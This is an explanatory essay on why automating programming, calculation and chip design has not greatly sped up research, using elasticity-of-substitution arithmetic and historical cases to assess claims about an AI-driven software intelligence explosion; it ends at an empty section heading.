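# Why automating programming and laboratory work has not produced an explosion in research progress

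## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Research automation, the transfer of research steps from people to machines, began long before modern AI. Computers took over calculation, software libraries took over much routine programming, and instruments and robots took over laboratory procedures that technicians once did by hand. Some of these steps became a million times cheaper, yet research as a whole did not speed up nearly that much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to do other parts of the work, such as deciding which matrix a computer should invert.

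People now cite this history as evidence in a dispute about AI. AI companies already use AI systems to help build new ones. Some researchers expect that systems able to do all of that work would start a feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research and produces still better AI. In a software-only singularity, this loop runs on a fixed amount of computing hardware, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software again. In a software-biased singularity, the amount of hardware also grows, but software improves far faster.

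Past automation can help forecast such a loop only if AI resembles it. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who modelled AI and growth, suggested treating AI as the next phase of automation, after steam, electricity and semiconductors, because people could then learn from historical experience. They offered this as an assumption and also explored alternatives.

### What Erdil and Barnett argue

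In spring 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett drew the sceptical lesson from the history of automation in their essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The newsletter carries its authors' opinions, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. The passage on past automation is one paragraph of a longer argument, and its reasoning is roughly as follows.

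1. Researchers have automated programming continuously, first with specialised software libraries and lately with tools built on large language models. Inventors have also produced many kinds of labour-saving laboratory equipment.
2. No explosion in research progress followed. The benefits were "rather marginal".
3. So research tasks are probably fairly strong complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others, and the tasks left over hold back the whole.
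4. AI research is probably not an exception.
5. So a software-only or software-biased singularity is unlikely.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Erdil and Barnett word more cautiously than the list does. They write that the record is consistent with strong complementarity, but it may be consistent with many other explanations too. They also give no figure for "rather marginal", so a reader cannot tell how small the benefits were or how large they should have been if the tasks were not complements.

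Erdil and Barnett acknowledge a gap in the step from 3 to 4. The historical evidence concerns how well research tasks, such as coding and pipetting, can make up for one another. But a software-only singularity depends on whether more research effort can make up for a shortage of experiments when the hardware to run them stays fixed. Erdil and Barnett say that past automation does not directly settle this, and they describe all their evidence on the question as "low quality", including a comparison with how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They defend their conclusion as a default expectation and do not rule out that AI research is an unusual field in which complementarity is weak enough for a singularity.

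### Tasks, complements and returns to research

Suppose a baker is trying to develop a better loaf. Each trial involves four tasks: deciding what to change in the recipe, kneading the dough, baking it and judging the bread. If she buys a machine that kneads in seconds, she gains some time, but she still has to choose the next recipe. Kneading and baking are complements, so extra dough is of little use to her when she has only one small oven. The oven has become the bottleneck, the task or input whose scarcity limits total output. Some economists call this a "weak link" instead.

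Tasks can also be substitutes. If kneading took almost no effort, the baker might think less hard about the recipe, mix a hundred variants and keep whichever dough felt right. Kneading would then replace some of her judgement. Scientists do something similar when they search by brute force instead of reasoning out where to look. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0, the baker needs her tasks in fixed proportions. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

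The value 1 is the dividing line between a task's share of spending falling and rising as the task gets cheaper. This cost share, s, is the fraction of research spending, or of researchers' time, that goes to the task. If kneading took one hour of every ten, its cost share was 10%. When kneading gets cheaper, the baker does more of it. If σ is below 1, the increase is too small to maintain her spending on kneading, so its share falls. If σ is above 1, she does so much more that the share rises. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays the same.

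Each of the baker's improvements will also take more work than the last, for reasons that have nothing to do with substitution. The first might take two trials and the next six. Economists call this ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found this pattern wherever they looked across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s.

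Automating AI research can speed up progress, because better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains a worked example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of progress doubles the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. In the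 model, progress then becomes infinite after eight months.

The two outcomes differ because of r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the cumulative effort put into it. In the slow example r is about 0.6, and in the fast one about 1.7. When r is above 1, progress accelerates if nothing else limits it.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out methods for estimating it, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports the results. The central estimate for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of effort and improvement, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Four other kinds of software, including computer vision, had median estimates above 1, but from far sparser data. The estimate for the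 whole US economy is about 0.32. Erdil and Barnett take such estimates to mean that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to progress.

A value of r above 1 means that effort can overcome diminishing returns if effort is all that research needs. Complementarity matters because r does not measure how much extra effort helps when experiments, or tasks that only people can do, fail to grow along with it.

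### How much one cheaper task should help

A standard calculation gives what a research team should gain when one of its tasks improves. The team spends a fraction s of a fixed budget on the task, which then becomes λ times more productive, so the same amount of it costs 1/λ as much. If the team keeps using all its tasks in the old proportions, research that used to cost one dollar now costs 1 − s + s/λ dollars. For the baker, with s = 0.1 and kneading made practically instant, a ten-hour trial takes nine hours, and she gets through 1.11 times as many. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole.

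Keeping to the old proportions is the worst case. A team that can make any use of extra amounts of the cheap task will use more of it and save on the others. To calculate the result, economists usually assume a CES production function, a formula that combines inputs into output with one constant elasticity of substitution. The gain in research per dollar, G, is then

G = (1 − s + s·λ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

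When σ = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes λ^s, so if a task has a cost share of 10%, the overall improvement is the tenth root of the task's improvement. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) derives the same result in different notation in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, and his central value of θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

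The formula also assumes that the team can move the money it saves on the cheapened task to the others. Where it cannot, perhaps because a grant pays for equipment and nothing else, the gain is smaller when σ is below 1: the exponent outside the bracket shrinks by a factor of σ, and the one on λ becomes (σ−1)/σ. Jones has an example with two equally important inputs, one of which improves without limit. At σ = 0.5, and with nothing moved, output can at most double. If the money could move, the ceiling would be four times the old output. (This is also why Jones associates Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5 and not with 0. He has in mind a system whose parts keep the resources they started with.)

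Two examples show what the formula implies. In the first, a tool, perhaps a good programming assistant, makes researchers three times as productive at a task that takes up 30% of their spending. In the second, researchers become a million times more productive at a task that takes up 10% of their spending, as happened with arithmetic.

| σ | Gain when s = 0.3 and λ = 3 | Gain when s = 0.1 and λ = 1,000,000 |
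|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.39 | about 4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 100,000 |

In the first example, σ hardly matters. The team gets between a quarter and three-fifths more research for the same money whether the tasks are perfect complements or fairly good substitutes, and nobody measures research output well enough to tell a gain of 1.31 times from one of 1.39 times. In the second example, the possible gains range from 11% to a factor of 100,000. Researchers can therefore infer σ from enormous improvements but not from modest ones.

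Erdil and Barnett's examples include the "rather marginal" benefit from tools that made programmers somewhat faster. Every value of σ in the table predicts a small benefit from such tools, so this example is almost no evidence about complementarity. If their historical argument works, it is because of the cases where a research task became thousands or millions of times cheaper.

The correct cost share to use in the formula is the share before the improvement. A calculation that takes up a negligible part of a laboratory's budget today may have taken up a substantial part when people worked with pencils and desk calculators, in which case using today's share would understate what the computer contributed.

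When σ is below 1, improving the one task can raise G no higher than (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). Jones calculates this limit for research in general. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves a third for everything else. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, then at σ = 0.5 progress would run 2.25 times as fast. But the third includes buildings, materials and particle accelerators. If AI could perform only half of the tasks in it, infinite improvement in that half would speed progress up by 44%.

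### Two tests for a historical case

The simplest test is whether a field's final output jumped when one of its research tasks became vastly faster. Jones proposes this as a thought experiment and answers it from his own discipline, economics. He writes that inverting by hand the matrix behind a single large regression would take him his whole life, and that his computer does it in a minute. A working life of forty years contains roughly five million working minutes, so λ here is in the millions. If σ were 2 and regression had once had a cost share of even 1%, economics should by now be advancing tens of thousands of times faster than it did, which it plainly is not. Jones says the same of telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers, and of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. He argues that AlphaFold's radical gain at one step does not speed up drug design as a whole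 very much.

"Output" has to mean whatever the research is for. If a laboratory can read genomes a million times more cheaply, it will read many more of them, and counting those genomes would only measure λ again. Output should be measured in new medicines, or whatever else people wanted the genomes for.

The output test is good at ruling out high values of σ but poor at distinguishing among lower ones. The second example in the table gives a gain of 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and about 4 at σ = 1, and it is not obvious how to establish whether economics has become four times as productive per dollar since people stopped inverting matrices by hand. Jones relies here on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated the strength of bottlenecks separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complementarity in all of them, with a median equivalent to σ of about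 0.5. That study compared combinations of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

A second test is how a task's share of total cost changes as the task gets cheaper. The share should fall if σ is below 1 and rise if σ is above 1. These changes are large enough to see even where the gain in output is not. In the example with a threefold improvement, a share that starts at 30% falls to about 20% at σ = 0.5 and rises to 56% at σ = 2. After a millionfold improvement, a share that starts at 10% falls to about 0.01% at σ = 0.5 and rises to nearly 100% at σ = 2. The test also requires only accounts or timesheets, not a measure of scientific progress.

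Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips now hold some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s and computers have spread into nearly every workplace. Computer prices fell faster than use grew, as expected if σ is below 1. In their own model, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1. Neither the income share nor those estimates are specific to research.

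A rising cost share is ambiguous evidence about σ, because spending on a machine goes up when people find new jobs for it, whatever σ is. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu with separating the two forces involved. Handing more tasks to machines raises the machines' share of income, while improving machines at the tasks they already do lowers it. If a scientist spends more of her week on code than her predecessors did, despite far better tools, she may be replacing other kinds of work with programming, which would point to σ above 1, or she may be doing analyses that nobody used to attempt. A share that falls even as people find new uses, as the computers' share has since 2000, is much stronger evidence for complements.

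Passing both tests would not rule out other explanations for a disappointing record, some of which could operate alongside complementarity. The automated task may have had such a small cost share that making it free could not have helped much, unless it could substitute for other tasks. Ideas may have been getting harder to find at the same time, so that researchers needed the better tools just to maintain the old pace. Scientists may have adopted the tools slowly, or not reorganised their work to use them, in which case part of the gain is still to come. The gain may also have occurred but not been measured. Forethought raises this difficulty for AI software itself, where it is unclear how much progress to credit to a change like the one that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

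## Computers, programming languages and scientific software libraries

The word "computer" dates from the early 1600s and, until the middle of the twentieth century, meant a person who calculates. Teams of computers, many of them women from the late nineteenth century onwards, divided long calculations among themselves and worked on the parts in parallel. A separate team often repeated the whole calculation to catch mistakes.

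Marlyn Meltzer did this work just before machines took it over. The Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia hired her for weather calculations, mainly because she could operate an adding machine, and from 1943 she calculated artillery trajectories. In 1945 she became one of the first six programmers of ENIAC, the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer, which was designed for artillery calculations. Instead of doing the arithmetic herself, she now told the machine what to calculate, a task that had barely existed before.

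### Automating the programmer

Early programmers wrote a separate machine instruction for each elementary step of a calculation. They used numerical codes or assembly language, which replaces the codes with short names but still needs roughly one line per instruction. Several groups wrote software to take over part of this work, but John Backus, who led the team behind FORTRAN at IBM, recalled in his history of the language that all the early "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten.

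FORTRAN largely avoided this penalty. Its compiler translated statements resembling ordinary mathematical formulas into machine instructions. IBM delivered the compiler in April 1957. EBSCO's *IBM Develops the FORTRAN Computer Language* describes FORTRAN as the first widely accepted high-level language, meaning one in which a single statement can stand for many machine instructions.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes one early job. After a one-day course and some more time with the manual, a programmer wrote his program in four hours, using 47 statements. An IBM 704 computer translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave the wrong output, so he found the faulty statement and rewrote it, which fixed the program. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and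 that the result would not have run much faster. If those were eight-hour days, FORTRAN made the coding about six times as fast. Backus and colleagues warned that one job is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's designers choose it.

Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that FORTRAN reduced the cost of programming and debugging by about four to one. After a year and a half of use, it was producing an estimated half or more of all new instructions for some sixty IBM 704 installations. Backus was judging his own product, but so many customers are unlikely to have switched so quickly for a small saving. Slow adoption therefore can't explain any disappointment in research progress, at least among these early users.

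We can infer little about σ from a fourfold improvement, as with the threefold one in the previous section. If programming had taken 30% of a research team's spending, the gain would range from 1.3 times at σ = 0 to 1.9 times at σ = 2.

A compiler makes a routine quicker to write, but a library, which is a collection of finished routines, spares most programmers from writing it at all. IBM's first FORTRAN manual, from 1956, already provided for library routines. Specialists later published shared collections for linear algebra, such as LINPACK and its successor LAPACK, and companies sold statistical packages such as SAS and Stata. A scientist who once had to write and test her own routine for solving equations could now call one that an expert had written and thousands of people had tested. This removed nearly all the work of producing the routine, though she still had to know which equations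 she wanted to solve.

### What tools leave for the programmer to do

In his influential 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, explained why programming tools would bring smaller and smaller gains. He divided the difficulty of software into two parts. The accidental part comes from the means of expressing a program, such as awkward machine instructions or a long wait for each test run. The essential part is working out exactly what the program should do and how all the details fit together. With FORTRAN, programmers no longer had to keep track of individual machine instructions, but they still had to decide what a payroll system should do about an employee who changes jobs in the middle of a month.

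Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He reasoned, as in Amdahl's law, that removing all accidental difficulty could bring a tenfold improvement only if that difficulty took up at least nine-tenths of the work, and he thought earlier tools had already reduced it well below that. He believed that high-level languages alone had made programmers at least five times as productive.

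Fred Brooks's account fits the figures for FORTRAN. If a compiler cut the cost of a program by three-quarters, at least three-quarters of the cost in the 1950s must have been accidental, meaning that it came from the tools rather than from the problem itself. That left much less for the next compiler to remove.

The computer scientist David Harel, one of Brooks's critics, argued in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992) that someone could have written the same pessimistic essay in 1952, just before decades of enormous improvement. Brooks answered in the 1995 anniversary edition of his book *The Mythical Man-Month* that the essay would have been false in 1952, because accidental difficulty dominated programming then. He conceded that the size of the accidental part was a question of fact that somebody could in principle measure, and that his own estimate, half of the work or less, was only an opinion.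 If it were half, a tool that eliminated all the accidental work would make programmers twice as productive.

Another critic, Brad Cox, thought that a market in reusable software components could deliver what Brooks had ruled out. Their views overlapped, since Brooks had written that the most radical way to build software was to buy what somebody else had already made. A library saves its users essential work as well as accidental work, because its author has already decided how the routine should behave. But this works only where many people need the same thing, and research programs often do something that nobody has done before, at least in the part that matters most to the researcher.

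Programming is only part of a research project, so Brooks's bound is tighter for research than for programming alone. Suppose that programming takes 30% of a project and that half of the programming is accidental. A tool that removed all of the accidental work would save 15% of the project, so the same money would pay for 1.18 times as much research. A tool that could also decide what to build would escape Brooks's bound on programming, but the other 70% of the project would remain. The calculation also assumes that researchers would write the same programs as before. Researchers with better tools usually write more ambitious programs, so they may gain more than the bound allows if the extra programming can replace some of their other work.

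Industry figures are compatible with Brooks's prediction. Jones and Tonetti report total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, for several American industries from 1987 to 2017. In computer manufacturing it grew by 12.8% a year, which compounds to a factor of nearly 50. In publishing, the category that includes software, it grew by 1.8% a year, or about 1.7 times over the three decades, even though programmers had these better computers and thirty years of new languages and libraries. But the category also includes newspapers and books, and statisticians can easily miss improvements in what software does, so the true figure for programming could be much higher.

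### A regression by hand

Economists offer a harder test than programmers do, because one of their routine tasks, regression, became at least tens of thousands of times faster. Regression is the standard method of estimating how one quantity varies with several others. Benjamin Jones's example from the previous section is a regression with a million observations. He said in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the San Francisco Federal Reserve, that it would take him a lifetime by hand, and that he would make an algebraic error somewhere along the way, while his computer does it in a minute (Jones, 2026).

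A rough calculation supports his claim. A regression with ten variables requires 55 sums of products, each over every observation. For a million observations, that means 55 million multiplications. At ten seconds each on a desk calculator and 2,000 working hours a year, they would take about 76 years.

But no economist before computers attempted anything of the kind. She would more likely have had fifty years of annual data, which would have required 2,750 multiplications, or about one working day, and then perhaps another hour to solve the equations. Ten such regressions in a six-month project would have taken slightly less than a tenth of her time. A computer that does each regression in a second is about 30,000 times faster. The formula should use this speedup rather than the much larger one, because she would not have spent any time on the larger calculation.

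With these numbers, research per dollar should rise about 1.2 times at σ = 0.5, 2.5 times at σ = 1 and 3,000 times at σ = 2. Jones says that economists do not seem to him to be advancing their understanding at ten times the old rate, though he concedes that it is hard to know what to measure. The formula gives a tenfold gain at a σ of about 1.2, so if he is right, σ is no higher than that, and economists could not replace most of their other work with cheap calculation. In his 2025 paper, Jones goes further and takes the absence of an explosion as a sign that σ is probably near 0.5, but the output test is too imprecise to distinguish that from a σ of 1.

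Jones's description of an economist's work is a more persuasive account of the remaining obstacles. The researcher starts with a question and looks for data and a method that suit it. She often discovers that the data are missing something, and either finds another measure or starts again. If a result survives, she tests it in several ways before writing it up. Statistical software performs one of these steps almost perfectly. Jones says economists still struggle to find the right conceptual models and ways of using data that would settle important questions.

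### Particle physics

Particle physicists were among the earliest scientific users of computers, but automating one step of their work left another as the bottleneck. HSF Training's *History of HEP and ML*, a course for physicists, describes how Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley bought an IBM 650 in 1955 to analyse particle collisions. The program to calculate a particle's energy and momentum was easy to write because it only required a formula. But the particles appeared as tracks in photographs from a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles, and the computer could not find the tracks. For the first ten or twenty years, people, mostly women, had to look at each photograph and mark where the tracks began and where they went.

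Arithmetic and track-finding were close to perfect complements here, so a faster computer did not help a physicist who was waiting for someone to read the photographs. In the 1960s the physicist Paul Hough developed a method for detecting tracks automatically. According to *Symmetry* magazine, computer scientists later used it to help machines recognise objects in images. By the 1970s events were arriving too fast for human scanners, and track-finding programs had replaced them. The number of events per second has kept rising exponentially since. The programs have themselves become a bottleneck when a collision produces very dense tracks, because they try every plausible combination.

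This greatly improved a task that had actually limited the research, but progress does not grow in proportion to the number of events. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so a physicist needs 100 times as many to measure something ten times as precisely. And if no new particle exists within an accelerator's range, more events from that accelerator will not reveal one. The next discovery may have to wait for a bigger machine, which takes years and a great deal of money to build.

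The economist Bronwyn Hall uses particle physics as a similar example in her comment on Jones's paper. As Jones summarises Hall (2025), computers radically improved key tasks in the field, but people still perform a high share of the important ones. One reason is that new tools bring new work for people. Human scanners disappeared, but large collaborations formed to design, calibrate and cross-check detectors. At the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, physicists check observations by running several detectors built on different principles, each under a different multinational team. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* connects this practice with the large volume of data in such fields.

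### What the cost share shows

The output test is weak where nobody can measure scientific progress, so the cost-share test should help there. The best-known evidence is for the whole economy, where computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1.

The direction of the change supports them, but its size needs explaining. Suppose that a unit of computing became a thousand times cheaper after 2000, compared with other inputs. With a fixed list of uses and the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume, the share should have fallen from 4.3% to less than 0.04%. It fell by less than a third. Taken alone, that would imply a σ of about 0.95, or about 0.84 if computing became only ten times cheaper.

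Jones and Tonetti's model can account for this, because new uses for computers pushed the share back up. But then the share reflects the net effect of two large opposing forces, and nobody can estimate σ from it without knowing how strong each was. The decline is good evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3.

Jones said in his talk that computing per dollar had improved by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while total factor productivity had only tripled. Severe bottlenecks are not needed to explain this difference, because a technology with a small cost share can improve enormously and still raise total productivity only a little. If computers had a constant 3.5% share of income throughout and σ was exactly 1, a 10^17-fold improvement would have raised productivity about fourfold. If computing improved only as much as the number of transistors on a chip, which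 Jones and Tonetti say grew by a factor of 50 million, productivity would have risen by a factor of about 1.9.

There is even less evidence about research. Jones and Tonetti's series covers private business as a whole, and most businesses do little research. A company needs only so much computing to run its payroll, so it can keep the savings when prices fall. A climate scientist is more likely to spend the savings on a finer grid, because her model can use as much computing as she can afford. Computing's share of research budgets could therefore have risen while its share of business income fell.

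National statistics on research spending do not show how much goes on computers, because the third that is not spent on wages combines them with buildings, materials and instruments. Some figures exist for single projects. According to HSF Training, Alvarez's group paid $0.2 million for its computer and $1.25 million for its detector, and the accelerator had cost $9 million. The computer was about 14% of the cost of the group's own equipment, or 2% with the accelerator included. Determining whether that share has since risen or fallen would require the same figures for a modern experiment, and even a rise might only mean that physicists had found new uses for computers.

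Equipment also complicates the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask whether research productivity would still be falling steeply if economists counted research equipment as an input alongside researchers. In the simple equation they use as an illustration, progress depends on both. If each researcher has had more and better equipment over time but produces fewer ideas than her predecessors, then ideas must have become even harder to find than the number of researchers alone would suggest. In that case, computers may have contributed a great deal by keeping progress from slowing.

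### Research that nobody could do before

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that people already performed, so they leave out some of the most important uses of computers. Soon after the Second World War, mathematicians at Los Alamos invented Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, to follow neutrons through a nuclear reaction. Astronomers now simulate whole universes under different assumptions about cosmology. Biologists assemble genomes by matching up enormous numbers of short overlapping fragments, and the OECD notes that automated sequencing created the discipline of bioinformatics. *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* (Lynch, 2026) describes AI that simulates 1,000 years of climate in a day.

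Economists call tools of this kind "inventions of methods of invention". Baily, Byrne and colleagues give the compound microscope as an example and argue that generative AI is another, though they caution that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to spread through the economy. The formula for G cannot measure the value of such tools. A climate simulation, for example, had a cost share of zero in 1940 because no amount of money could have bought one, so the formula gives a gain of zero.

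Jones and Tonetti treat seemingly new tasks as new procedures for tasks people have always performed. Farmers, for example, once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They chose this approach because, if tasks are complements, every extra task can hold up production, so inventing tasks could make the economy poorer. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks, and it made many of the same predictions.

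The agricultural analogy fits some kinds of research better than others. A regression package is a new procedure for an old task. A climate model is arguably also a new procedure for an old task, predicting the climate, but the old procedure hardly worked, so the improvement is too large for the comparison to mean much. A fixed list of tasks will understate what computers did for science wherever they let researchers answer questions they previously could not.

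Even so, new fields have not removed the bottlenecks in research. Climate modellers still need observations to test their models against, and geneticists who have assembled a genome still have to find out what the genes do. The Stanford astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, whom Lynch quotes, says that AI "changes what problems are tractable, but it doesn't tell us what problems matter". Where the new fields led to better medicines, materials or machines, the benefits should also appear in total factor productivity, which grew by only 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

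Growth can depend heavily on automation even when its rate stays steady. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The estimate covers every kind of automation across the economy, assumes σ = 0.3 and relies on an AI system's judgement of which tasks were automated when, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Erdil and Barnett's "rather marginal" refers to how little research sped up, and research might still have been much slower without computers.

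## Chip design, where better chips run the tools that design better chips

Chip design is perhaps the clearest example of progress that stayed steady while machines took over most of the work. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the electronic switches that chips use to compute. Engineers drew its layout by hand, and technicians cut the shapes out of large sheets of red plastic film, then photographed them at a much smaller size to make the stencils for manufacturing. The largest processors now have more than a hundred billion transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers rely on electronic design automation, software that took over this work one step at a time.

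### What the tools took over

Drafting was the first part of chip design to be automated. During the 1970s engineers began to draw layouts on computer screens, where they could copy a finished piece of circuit a thousand times and check automatically whether any two wires ran too close together. Simulation programs arrived at about the same time. One of them, SPICE, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s, calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit, so an engineer can find a mistake before paying a factory to make the chip.

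Placement and routing followed. A placement program assigns each component a position on the chip, and a routing program finds paths for the wires between them. Components that exchange many signals should sit close together, because long wires slow the chip and waste power. Even a small chip has too many possible arrangements to try, so the programs use rules of thumb that find a good layout but rarely the best one.

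From the late 1980s, logic synthesis software took over choosing logic gates, small groups of transistors that each perform one operation, such as checking whether two signals are both on. The designer now uses something like a programming language to describe what the circuit should do at every tick of the clock, such as add two numbers and store the result. The software then works out which gates can do that, much as a FORTRAN compiler works out the machine instructions for a formula.

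Chip design software runs on chips, so better chips help engineers design the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mention this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an earlier example of the kind of feedback loop they think AI could start. They suggest that AI might be able to do more of the work on its successor than a chip can. A faster chip speeds up simulation and layout, but people still have to decide what the next chip is for and build the factory to make it.

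### The industry's estimate of what the tools saved

For many years the chip industry published a joint forecast of its technical needs, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The chapter on design tools, ITRS's *Design* (2011), puts the cost of designing the hardware of a typical chip for portable devices at $25.7 million. With the methods of 1990, designing the same hardware would have cost about $7.7 billion, or 300 times as much.

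The research firm Gartner/Dataquest put a designer's output in 1990 at 4,000 gates a year and credited each major innovation with a percentage gain, which brought the figure to 1.2 million gates by 2009. The chip has 48.9 million gates, so it takes about 41 designer-years at the 2009 rate and 12,200 at the 1990 rate. Multiplying by the cost of an engineer and her software, about $630,000 a year, gives the two totals. The 300-fold saving is therefore just the 300-fold gain in gates per designer, expressed in dollars.

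Most of that gain came from reusing finished blocks of circuitry and filling chips with many identical processor cores, which together account for a factor of about 37. The gains listed for automation in the usual sense, through layout, synthesis, verification and modelling tools, multiply to a factor of about five, close to the fourfold saving that Backus reported for FORTRAN. Reusing circuitry saves real work, as software libraries do, but a company that puts eight copies of a core on a chip instead of four doubles its gates per designer without designing anything new. However, the count starts in 1990, so it leaves out what engineers had already gained from drafting on screens, simulation and the first synthesis programs.

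There are other reasons to distrust the figures. Kahng, who co-chaired the group that produced the cost model, cites it in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) as an example of "advocacy and messaging" for design tools at a time when the toolmakers' revenues had stagnated. A Japanese industry group also estimated that a designer in 1999 produced 360,000 gates of new circuitry a year, more than six times Gartner's figure of 56,000.

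Some of the recorded productivity gains also seem to be old forecasts that nobody went back and checked by measurement. In ITRS's *Design* (2001), the industry predicted that an "intelligent testbench" for checking designs would raise output by 37.5% in 2003, to 125,000 gates per designer. Ten years later, the roadmap recorded the same gain for 2003 but credited it to a simpler tool, and moved the intelligent testbench to 2012, again with a gain of 37.5%.

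Even if the figures were exact, no company would have saved $7.7 billion, because none would have hired 12,200 designers for one phone chip. ITRS concludes that without better tools, companies would have had to settle for chips that did less. A company that wanted only a 100,000-gate chip would have saved about $16 million, at 2011 prices, by using the new methods. The tools' real value lies between those two amounts and depends on how much more the larger chips were worth to their users.

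The cost model also gives rare data on how much research tools cost compared with researchers. In 1990 a designer's software cost about $99,000 a year, or 35% of the combined cost of the designer and her tools. According to ITRS, labour's share has since risen, even as the tools improved enormously. We would expect this if σ is below 1, but a few companies set the prices of these tools, so their cost doesn't reliably indicate how much easier the work became.

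### Eighteen times the researchers

The roadmap's model covers only design. Bloom and colleagues measured the research behind Moore's law as a whole, including work on manufacturing. They added up research spending between 1971 and 2014 by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then divided it by the average income of male college graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for research equipment. The count leaves out most improvements in that equipment, so chip density may have become even harder to improve than the figures suggest. Growiec and colleagues make the same argument about research in general.

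They assumed that chip density grew at a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years. Since research effort rose 18-fold while the assumed growth rate stayed constant, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. The rise in effort depends on which research counts. It is 8-fold if a company's spending counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader measure. Intel's spending rose almost 350-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

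Several critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, instead of a fixed percentage, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive over the same period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is no great surprise that doubling the density again took more people than the first doubling did.

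They are right that whether ideas got "harder" to find depends on the unit. But percentages are more useful for studying a feedback loop. Doubling the transistors on a chip roughly doubles the computing it can do, whether it starts with a thousand or a billion, and an explosion would show up as faster and faster doublings. Measured in percentages, chip progress took more and more research effort just to keep from slowing down.

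Guzey and colleagues also dispute the 18-fold figure. They start from the narrower estimate of 8, halve it because semiconductor research now also covers products such as solar cells, and divide by four, supposing that the most talented engineers moved into software. They halve it again because older companies may be less efficient, which leaves less effort per doubling in 2014 than in 1971. The estimate of 8 rests on data about chip research, but the three adjustments to it are guesses. The critics themselves think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed stayed constant, though their exercise does show that 18 is a rough number.

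The finding is stronger if progress is measured by computing power instead of the number of transistors on a chip. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that users care about computing power. The speed of microprocessors grew by 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, but only by 9% a year between 2011 and 2014, and the research spending needed to double it rose by about 18% a year. The shrinking of circuits also fell behind schedule, and ITRS (2013) expected improvements in wire spacing to come every three years instead of every two.

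### What a steady trend can hide

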